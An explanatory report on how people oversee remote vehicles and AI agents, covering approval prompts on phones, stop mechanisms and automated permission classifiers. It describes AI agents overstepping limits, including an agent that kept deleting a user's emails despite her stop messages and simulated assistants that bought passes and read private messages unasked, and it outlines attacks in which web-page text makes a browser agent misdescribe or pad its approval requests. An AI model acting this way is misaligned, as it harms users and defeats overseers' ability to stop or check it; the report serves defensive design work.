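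Waymo's assistants can send a car guidance as well as yes-or-no answers. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that they can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and see a 3D picture of what the car has detected. They can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, an assistant called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB.

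The company stresses that the car's software can reject an assistant's advice. This protects only weakly against a wrong answer to a factual question, because a car that needs help reading a bus's signals may have little basis for overruling the answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt the industry's assurances that cars would ignore dangerous advice.

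Investigators have not published what the assistant saw, how long they looked, whether they rewound the video, or whether they could have replied "can't tell". They have not explained the wrong answer either. Several explanations are possible:

- The assistant may have seen other drivers passing the bus and concluded that its signals were off.
- The view may have been poor, or the assistant may have looked at a moment when the lights were between flashes. That would not explain missing the stop arms.
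- The assistant may have hurried. In its own letter to Markey, Waymo explains that it measures assistants on both correctness and handling time. It also withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake, which gives them a reason to be careful.
- The picture may have been out of date, a possibility that Markey's office raises. An ordinary delay of a fraction of a second could hardly matter with a bus that was standing still, but a faulty connection might.

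Markey asked each company for details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined, calling such records confidential.

The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) presents the cause as settled, but the preliminary report leaves it under investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB has since added a 25 March incident to the investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

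A separate regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is examining the cars' software. Waymo had recalled its cars in December 2025 to fix a fault that could make them stop for a school bus and then drive on. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator began reviewing that fix on 9 November 2026, in a query covering 2,895 vehicles. It did so because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. It isn't yet clear how many of those violations followed a wrong answer from an assistant and how many were caused by the software alone.

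### Delay, frame rate and field of view

Researchers have measured remote control of machines since the early 1960s, mostly with people who steer or manipulate something directly. In 1963 Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell studied people operating a remote manipulator with a delay between each movement and its visible result. Instead of moving continuously, the operators learned to make a small move, wait to see what it had done, and then make the next one. The total time is then roughly

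time without delay + number of waits × delay

A task with ten waits takes about 30 seconds longer if the delay is three seconds.

Much shorter delays cause trouble when a task requires continuous movement. In a 1993 experiment by Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware, people used a mouse to move a pointer onto targets. When the pointer lagged by 225 milliseconds instead of about 8, they took 64% longer and made about three times as many errors.

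In 2007, Jessie Chen, Ellen Haas and Michael Barnes reviewed more than 150 papers on remotely operated robots and found that delay, low frame rates and narrow camera views all make operators perform worse. Another review that year, by Chen and Jennifer Thropp, found that performance on many tasks tends to suffer below about 15 frames a second. A camera that covers 60 degrees shows a sixth of the robot's surroundings at a time, so the operator has to remember the rest, as plant operators do when they switch between pages.

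Self-driving companies reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds to Markey's office. Motional's delay was 300 milliseconds from the car to the remote assistant and 80 milliseconds back. A car moving at 35 miles an hour travels almost 20 feet in those 380 milliseconds, not counting the time the assistant needs to think. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it found none that identifies a dangerous delay for remote advice.

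Most of these companies don't let assistants drive, but Tesla's operators can take over a car at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo reports that its cars usually get an answer within seconds, so most of the wait comes from people handling the request. The same is true of approvals on a phone, where a quarter-second network delay hardly matters if the reviewer doesn't look at the phone for ten minutes. The laboratory figures on delay are therefore poor estimates of how well people approve commands, but they matter more for someone trying to interrupt an agent while it works.

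### One person and many machines

The engineers Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can handle, which they call fan-out:

fan-out = (time a robot can work alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1

Suppose a coding agent can work for ten minutes between requests and each request takes one minute to review. One person could then supervise 11 agents. If reviewing on a phone took four minutes, they could supervise only three. With more agents, they would have to leave some waiting or review requests less carefully.

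The formula's estimate is too high because it assumes that requests arrive one at a time. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell showed in 2008 that the estimate drops when the formula includes the time vehicles spend waiting for a busy operator.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Each request goes to whoever is free and qualified to answer it, rather than to an assistant watching that particular car. If every car were on the road and each request took 20 seconds, for example, the assistants would be fully occupied once each car needed help every 14 minutes. Outsiders can't check how close the companies come to such a limit, because all seven refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars need help.

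More recently, Julie Adams and colleagues studied a US military field exercise in which one person commanded a swarm of about 100 robots. The commander completed the missions, although the estimated workload often passed the overload threshold. Because the commander mostly gave orders to groups of robots, the result suggests that one person can give broad instructions to many machines, but it doesn't show that they could catch a bad action by a single robot.

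### Messages that could not stop an agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, noticed what an agent was doing wrong but could not stop it from her phone. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and connects to chat apps (Krebs on Security, 2026).

Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox. She said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more, and that the agent lost her instruction as a result.

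Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot. At 6:00 pm she asked what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while it kept running commands to clear out old email. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

Yue's chat messages appear to have been only requests to the model, whereas at the computer she could shut down the program that runs the agent. Screen size was not the main fault, since the chat displayed the agent's commands and she understood them well enough to object. The same messages would probably have failed if she had typed them into the same chat on a large monitor.

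OpenClaw did have an enforced stop. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made soon after the incident, shows that a message had previously halted the agent only if it consisted of one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. None of Yue's messages matched, which probably explains why they failed. If so, "stop" by itself might have worked where "STOP OPENCLAW" did not. This is an inference from the code, and other faults may have contributed.

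A message that matches nothing on such a list becomes part of the conversation. *Mid-Run Steering*, the documentation of another agent program, describes a separate command for each route. One holds the user's text until the agent has finished its current step, and the agent then reads it and adapts. The other ends the agent's run immediately. The first command suits an amendment, such as a reminder to check the logs as well, but it is a poor way to stop an agent because the model has to read the message, understand it and comply.

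OpenClaw (2026) released an update a day or two after the incident that added more phrases, including several in other languages, and made the program ignore punctuation at the end of a message. OpenClaw's current list contains all three of Yue's commands. But a message still has to match a phrase exactly, and "stop deleting my email" is not on the list. Someone watching their inbox disappear is unlikely to remember which phrases work, so a stop button would be safer than a longer list.

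### What a remote stop needs

A remote stop must act outside the model. The program that carries out the agent's commands should stop running them, whatever the model writes next. The stop also has to skip any queue of waiting messages. Motor-control software has the same requirement. tl-elliptec's *The stop() command* explains that the library sends a stop as an urgent message, because an ordinary one would wait behind the command it was meant to interrupt.

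The stop must also reach everything the agent has started. OpenClaw's documentation treats background processes separately from the agent's main run, so stopping the conversation may leave a process running. A second safeguard is to let the user revoke the agent's access to the email account, which would work even if the agent's program had stopped responding.

The user needs an acknowledgement, and it should come from the program that enforced the stop, because a message from the model saying "I've stopped" is only an agent's report on its own work. A useful acknowledgement would list what has ended, what is still running and the last action completed. If none arrives within a few seconds, the user knows to try something else. Yue spent at least three minutes sending messages that had no visible effect.

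Finally, the stop has to work faster than the harm accumulates. For deleted emails, the loss is

deletion rate × (time to notice + time to send the stop + time for it to take effect)

The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports that Yue lost hundreds of emails. Suppose an agent deletes 100 emails a minute and the user notices after 30 seconds.

| How the user stops the agent | Time to send | Time to take effect | Emails lost |
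|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced stop button on the phone | 10 s | 2 s | 70 |
| Message that the agent reads after its current step and obeys | 10 s | 50 s | 150 |
| Three minutes of failed messages, then a one-minute run to the computer | 240 s | 0 s | 450 |

The button is much better than the run, but the user still loses 50 emails before noticing anything. To lose no more than 20, the user would have to stop the agent within 12 seconds of the first deletion, which is unrealistic for someone who isn't already looking at the phone. Having the software pause after every 20 deletions until the user confirmed would help more, because the loss could not exceed 20 however slowly the user reacted.

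A reviewer cannot stop some actions once they have started. Once the programmer's branch reaches the public server, anyone can copy the password, so the only useful control is to refuse beforehand. Similarly, with the motor library, a motor told to move to a set position will finish the move even if it receives a stop command.

Stopping can itself cause harm. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer had to get in and drive the car out of the way. Similarly, an agent stopped halfway through moving a company's records could leave some in the old system and some in the new. The reviewer may therefore need to tell a stopped agent how to finish or undo the work, or send someone to do it by hand.

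## What should an approval request on a small screen contain?

### Show what the action will change

Many approval requests show a command and leave the user to work out what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, for example by wiping a drive or leaking credentials. In 31 of them, part of the problem was an approval prompt that did not make the effects clear. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

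People chose to publish these reports, so the figure can't show how often approval prompts mislead users. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, so better prompts could not have helped.

Showing the whole command is often not enough, because the same command can do different things in different folders. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to run `make clean && make` to clean up and rebuild a project. A file in the project defines what `make clean` does, so the command could delete temporary files in one folder and the source code and its history in another.

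Commands also take up a lot of space on a phone. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents simple file tasks, OpenAI's Codex added extra checks to even small edits, and its longest command was 330 characters. One such request just replaced a word in a file, a change that could easily be described on a watch.

Software has to detect a command's effects before it can display them. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated container and records what changes. A language model then reads the record and decides whether to keep or reverse the changes. They tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a counterpart in which the same command ran a harmless tool.

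| What the model could see | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions reduced harm, but the model still blocked most of the harmless twins of dangerous commands. With the observed effects, it could distinguish most dangerous commands from safe ones. The record of these effects was typically about 900 characters long, compared with more than 60,000 for the full log, so it could fit on a phone screen but not in a notification. People may not use the record as well as the model did, and a trial run can't reveal everything. For example, Caper cuts the container off from the network, so it can record a push's intended destination but can't complete the push and then undo it.

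YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built, lets a command run but keeps its changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The user can review all the changes at the end instead of judging each command in advance. In 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user an average of 0.9 times per task without YoloFS and 0.4 times with it. Reading a private key can't be undone, so YoloFS asks before allowing it. The request names the file instead of the command, which makes it short enough for a phone.

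YoloFS also shows the agent what each command changed. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed it and undid it. In the other three it accepted the damage, for example by treating the deletion of a source folder as a normal part of deployment. A user could still have rejected these changes, but no people took part in the tests, so the results don't show whether a user would have noticed the damage.

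The best evidence about people comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In one of its scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

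Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four designs.

| What the request contained | Unsafe actions approved | Good actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
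| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

The last design put the consequence just above the buttons. In the invoice example, the reviewer read there that the agent had built the attachment from raw rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The text did not label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the action with the instruction.

People who saw more evidence refused more safe and unsafe actions, but they also got better at telling the two apart. Calculated from the published totals, d′, a measure of this ability, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the consequence. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them brought a further adjusted gain of 7.9 percentage points, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended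 on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each of the two fullest designs.

Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that an approval card on a phone should use its few lines to show the action's consequence and the user's own instruction before the command. However, only 20 people used each design, and the study did not compare screen sizes.

The card should also tell the reviewer whether the action can be undone. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests. Interviewees cared about whether they could recover from a mistake, and one relied on backups and Git for this. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts explain whether and how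 the user can reverse an action, though they based this advice on what people said they consider and did not test such prompts. The information matters because in 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, the user could not fully repair the damage.

### Take the words from the action itself

Codeep, a coding agent, can send approval requests to a phone through the messaging app Telegram. The release notes for Codeep's *v3.0.0* (2026) describe a fault in its prompt, which shortened `git status` to `git`, including in the text sent to the phone. `git status` only lists changes, but `git push --force` would also have appeared as `git`. Codeep already saved the full command in its audit record, so the fix was to show that version to the user. The developer found the fault while using the product rather than through testing.

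An attacker can cause a similar mismatch deliberately. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes how text on a web page can lead an agent operating a browser to write a misleading summary of what it is about to do, or to pad the request until the dangerous part is out of view. Padding should be easier on a phone, since it takes fewer lines to push something off the screen.

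Their defence reads the recipient, the amount and the destination from the form that the browser is about to submit, rather than from the agent's description. It displays them in the browser's own frame, which a web page can't alter. Across the models tested, between 68% and 100% of the attacks succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with it. The agent completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. The approver in these tests was a simulation that followed fixed rules, so the results show that the card described the action correctly, but not that people would read it.

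Accurate text can also be useless if the reviewer can't understand it. Hardware wallets are small devices on which people approve cryptocurrency payments. They keep the owner's secret key off the computer, which may be infected, and show the transaction on their own screen. But for years they showed many complex transactions as strings of code that signers couldn't read. Approving a transaction this way is called blind signing. In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit after its signers approved a transaction that didn't do what they thought it did.

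The cryptocurrency industry's remedy is clear signing, in which the device translates a transaction into plain terms, such as who will receive how much of which currency. The device can do this only for kinds of transactions that have a reliable description of what they mean. Software for approving agents' actions has the same limitation. It can translate a code push or a purchase with a fixed template, but nobody can write a template for an arbitrary script. For a script, the observed effects are a better source for the description.

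The agent's explanation can be useful because it may reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task. The approval request should label it as the agent's reason and keep it separate from the facts that other software has checked.

### Make the approval apply only to what the person saw

Someone using a phone may answer a request long after it arrives, and the agent may have changed its work in the meantime. If a programmer approves a push at 5 pm based on a request from 4 pm, the branch may contain new files.

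A lecture at the University of Texas at Austin, UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, gives students a procedure for this:

1. The software prepares an exact description of the action, including its targets and the conditions that must hold.
2. It calculates a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the description changes.
3. The person approves that digest. The approval expires after 15 minutes and works only once.
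4. Just before acting, the software checks that the digest and the conditions are still the same.
5. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

For the push, the conditions would include the branch's latest saved version and whether the destination is public. If the repository became public after the request, the approval would no longer be valid. The expiry protects against changes the designer did not think to check for. UT Austin also warns against treating a reviewer's unavailability as agreement.

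*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) applies the same principle to customer-service agents. A separate program writes the confirmation and asks again if the action or its consequences change. It also distinguishes answering a question from giving permission, so when a customer gives a reason for cancelling an order, the agent must still ask before it cancels. Codeep ties each phone message to the currently open question, so a late tap on an old message does nothing.

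If the software enforces these rules correctly, it can't use an approval of one version to push another. Showing that the rules can prevent this kind of error doesn't require an experiment with people. The rules don't help a reviewer who approves the original version without noticing the password.

Expiry limits also cause delays. A 15-minute limit suits someone at a desk, but a person on a train may return to several expired requests. Each is then sent again, adding to the repetition that makes people stop reading. For someone who reviews slowly, a longer expiry combined with a strict check for changes may be the better compromise.

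### Offer more replies than yes and no

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the replies that current products allow. ChatGPT Actions and the default mode of the agent Manus offer only allow and deny. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets developers offer an edit option, so users can change an action's details before approving it. The coding agent Devin lets users attach comments when they review its plans.

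On a phone, a "change this" option could open a few ready-made replies, such as "take that file out and ask again", so the user doesn't have to type. The amended action needs its own approval, since the agent may misunderstand the correction.

A refusal can also apply to either one action or a whole approach. A user might forbid an agent to open a password file, or forbid anything that requires the password. A single Deny button doesn't show which the user meant. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest separating the two kinds of refusal.

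An option to "Decide later on a larger screen" helps when the phone doesn't show the evidence needed to decide or the user lacks the time. The agent should hold the action, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, and open the same request at the relevant lines when the user reaches a computer. Codeep already removes a question from one device when the user answers it on the other. The danger is that postponed requests pile up and the user then rushes through them.

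Few people opened the explanation in Chrome's security warnings, so the important facts should be visible on the card without opening "Show more". That option mainly helps reviewers who already suspect something.

"Don't ask again", a common extra button, needs particular care because it turns a decision about one action into a rule about many. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, Codex offers not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files, and a user who accepts lets it edit any file this way. A rule limited to a particular folder would be safer. A third of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, so a long run of approvals is poor evidence that the user wants such a rule.

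None of these sources tested whether extra reply options lead people to catch more errors. The argument for including them is that they let a reviewer who has noticed a problem respond sensibly.

### Ask for more effort only when the stakes are high

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the consequence design took about 17 seconds longer per request than the short description, and people refused about 31 more of every 100 unsafe actions. If one request in a hundred is unsafe, the design saves time overall only when a missed error would waste more than about 90 minutes. Someone who answers 50 requests a day would spend about 14 more minutes a day on them. People also found the work harder, with an average workload score of 43 compared with 27.

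People resent checks that seem pointless. One participant in *When Should Users Check?* said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself." *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends matching oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Designers who follow this advice can reserve the more demanding methods for a small share of requests.

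**Number matching** comes from login approvals. An attacker who has stolen a password can send request after request to the owner's phone, hoping for one careless tap on Approve. With number matching, the login screen shows a number that the owner has to type into the phone. An owner who isn't logging in can't see the number, so a careless tap can't let the attacker in. Microsoft made number matching standard for approval notifications in its Authenticator app in 2023.

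Number matching works for logins because the main thing to check is whether the person holding the phone started the login, and copying a number can confirm that. Copying a number from an agent's window would show only that someone had looked at the window.

A better adaptation would ask the programmer a question whose answer the software can check against the action. Before showing the destination, the app could ask who should be able to read the branch, offering "my team" and "anyone". If the programmer chose "my team" and the repository was public, the software would stop the push. This could catch a wrong destination even if the programmer never read the card. It would not catch the password if the programmer already knew the repository was public. Nobody seems to have tested this design.

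**Warnings that change appearance** are meant to counter habituation. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed security warnings repeatedly. Activity in the visual areas fell sharply by the second viewing, but it fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing. A later three-week experiment on people's own phones found that changing the design also affected behavior.

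Varying the card's appearance takes the reviewer almost no time, but rearranging its contents makes facts harder to find. A sensible compromise is to vary the color and frame while keeping the destination and consequence where people expect them. Designers can vary less on a lock screen because the phone's operating system controls most of a notification's layout.

**Asking for a judgement first** has a weaker record. In a 2021 study of 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them give their own answer first. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), these designs reduced overreliance where explanations had failed to, but people tended to dislike the ones that worked best.

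A newer experiment is closer to the task of approving an agent's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if one step changed, a third did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

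People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those who considered a changed step, but no group accepted significantly fewer than the control group. In one of the paper's statistical models, the assumption exercise is associated with less accurate feedback than in the control group, which contradicts the simple averages. Participants thought the changed-step exercise was the more helpful of the two, although the group that did it accepted the most flawed drafts. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", a stronger claim than the comparison with the control group supports.

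Requiring physicians to judge for themselves didn't improve their oversight either, so for now there is little reason to put a general reflection question on every approval card. A question about a specific fact, such as who should be able to read the branch, takes less time to answer, and the software can check the answer.

### Plant errors to find out whether people notice

Planting errors among approval requests can show whether reviewers are careful, which an approval log can't. Airports test X-ray screeners this way. Software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the scan of an ordinary bag, and the screener then finds out whether they caught it.

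For an agent, the program that carries out commands would insert a bad request among the real ones and discard it whatever the reviewer answered. It should reveal the test right after the answer, so that a reviewer who refused the request doesn't spend time investigating it. The hit rate is the share of planted requests that the reviewer refuses, and the share of ordinary requests refused gives a rough false-alarm rate.

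Measuring one person accurately takes a long time. For a 95% confidence interval, the number of planted errors needed is about

1.96² × hit rate × (1 − hit rate) ÷ margin²

Measuring a hit rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points requires about 96 planted errors. A reviewer who answers 20 requests a day, one in 50 of which contains a planted error, would need 240 working days to see that many. Twelve such reviewers would together see them in a month, but the result would be the average for the group.

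Even a rough measurement, with ten planted errors per person, would usually distinguish someone who catches nearly everything from someone who catches almost nothing. Anthropic planted only one command per tester, which is too few to make that distinction.

Planting errors also changes what it measures. If one real request in a hundred is harmful, adding one planted error in every 50 requests roughly triples the share of bad ones. Reviewers may then refuse more readily, so their hit rate may fall if the company stops planting errors. They may also learn to recognise planted errors that are cruder than an agent's real mistakes. Given the breast-screening result, it is safer to use planted errors to measure reviewers' performance than to rely on them to improve it.

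Finally, a planted error measures attention only if the card contains enough evidence to reveal it.

### The phone card, redesigned

The original phone card for the leaking push showed only the command. A card that follows these rules could have six short lines, about 250 characters in all.

| Line on the card | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|
| Publish branch `fix-login` to `acme/shop` | The pending command, with the nickname `origin` replaced by the real destination |
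| PUBLIC: anyone on the internet can read it | The repository's setting at that moment |
| Can't be undone once someone copies it | A fixed rule for public repositories |
| You asked: "Repair the login page" | The programmer's original instruction |
| 4 files changed, including a new test file | A comparison of the branch with the server |
| Possible database password in the test file | A password scanner |

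The card names the kind of secret but not the secret itself, because other people may see the card on a lock screen. The text may also pass through another company's servers, as Codeep's messages pass through Telegram.

Below these lines, the programmer could choose "Don't push", "Remove the password and ask again", "Show the lines", "Decide at my computer" or "Push". An approval would cover only this version of the branch and this destination. Because the destination is public and the scanner has found a possible password, choosing "Push" would also bring up a question asking whether the password is in use. Programmers often put made-up passwords in test files, and the programmer may know at once whether this one is real.

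This card would make the leak much easier to catch, but it has an unfair advantage because its designer knew what the error would be. Most of the improvement comes from the scanner's line, and a scanner can miss a password that looks like an ordinary phrase. The programmer would then see five accurate lines, with only the new test file as a weak clue that anything was wrong.

Comparing the files can also miss a password that the agent saved in one version and deleted in the next. A push normally sends every saved version in the branch's history that the server doesn't already have, so anyone could still find the password there even if the final files look clean. The scanner therefore has to check every version that the push would publish, and an agent told to remove the password has to remove it from the history too.

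The card's largest omission is the two hundred changed lines. The repair might let people log in with an expired password or lock out customers whose names contain an accent, and the card would look the same as for a correct repair. To find such a fault, the programmer has to run tests and read the new code alongside the functions that call it.

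## Which decisions should be made on a small screen?

Even a well-designed phone card can't show whether two hundred changed lines are correct, so some decisions should be handled another way. The programmer can make them at a larger screen, settle them in advance with a rule, leave them to an automated check, or approve a whole plan instead of its individual steps. Most products now mix these approaches, so the practical question is which approach to use for each decision.

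### Leaving routine actions to an automated check

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the starting mode for recent versions of Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor, on every plan.

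Automated checks are attractive for people who work from phones because a classifier gets the same evidence whether the user is at a desk or on a train, and it doesn't get tired. Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the company's paid testers did, and it raises few false alarms. In a company test published in March, an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user, and the session returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

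Two outside companies attacked the system before the launch. Apollo Research inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a repository was public, it missed 7%. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without permission checks, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

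Anthropic's figures for serious unrequested harm in real projects are harder to interpret. It found such harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded them from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity of at least 7, such as deleting rows from a live database, but the gap between the two modes held at every level Anthropic tested.

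These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how often it flagged each kind. Suppose it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto sessions. Serious harm would have occurred in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto sessions, which reverses the ranking. The figures are compatible with auto mode being safer but can't establish that it is.

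The classifier's mistakes suggest that a small screen could be useful for asking users whether they authorised a risky action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not asked it to overwrite the branch's history. The user could answer "Did you want me to overwrite the history?" on a watch without seeing any code, because they know what they meant. The difficulty is getting the software to ask, since the classifier won't trigger the question if it has already classed the action as authorised.

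Giri and Raina explain that Amazon's Kiro prompts the user when its reviewing model can't reach a decision. This keeps interruptions rare, but it selects requests by how uncertain the model is, not by whether the user can judge them. An action the model is uncertain about may well be hard for the user to judge from a phone card too.

Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes production changes, sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Some of its customers reserve similar work for human review. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks every step by hand when a session can change live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health stops auto mode from approving messages to other people. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a prototype that approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones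 to the chat app Slack for a person to review.

Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that their arrangements are safe. The two exceptions need different screens. A person can read a short message to a colleague in full on a phone, but a change to a company's servers may depend on settings in several files.

### Deciding in advance with standing rules

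A standing rule lets someone decide how to handle a type of action once, at a desk and without rushing, instead of on a phone each time it comes up. If the rule forbids the action, software can enforce it even when the person is tired or distracted. Claude Code, for example, applies users' deny rules even in the mode that bypasses other permission checks.

Ting Yan tested whether such rules protect people in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In the study, 113 U.S. residents who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks. The other seven were overreach, which nobody had asked for, and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

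One group reviewed every action. For another, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The last group wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. The share of overreach this group blocked can be calculated from the published counts.

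| | Approved every action | Model screened first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the group with the model was 14.5 points but not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests but did not reliably reduce the total time.

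The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. In this group, 148 overreach actions went ahead. Participants had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

People who wrote rules also approved more of the overreach they saw, 66.8% compared with 40.3% among those who had to approve each action. Some of this gap could arise because people who objected most strongly to a kind of action had already chosen "never" and so received no requests about it. But that can't explain why more overreach went ahead in total. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already made the important decisions, although Yan did not test this. All three groups felt about equally in control.

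Reading private information was the clearest missed opportunity for a "never" rule. No task required it, so the rule wouldn't have blocked any work, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They didn't know what tasks the day would involve, so keeping the choice open may have seemed prudent. Many then decided differently from how they had expected to. Before the simulation, participants had said which sample actions an assistant should never take, but when 56 of these came up later as requests, people approved 24.

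The experiment had no real money or messages at stake, and its four categories were broad. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment ended. Among the people assigned at random, the gap was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

Choosing "ask" as a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never" only postpones the decision. Someone with a phone may then make that decision in a hurry, from a notification, instead of at the desk where they wrote the rule. Rules are better suited to actions that a person can accept or rule out without knowing the details, as in "never read my bank records".

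It is tempting to set these results beside the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. Yan's 40.3% is a rate of approval, so the matching figure is that people who approved every action refused about 60% of the overreach. Even so, it doesn't follow that ordinary people supervise agents four times as well as paid testers:

- Approving overreach isn't always an error. Most people (88%) let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the approval rate falls from 40% to 32%. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous.
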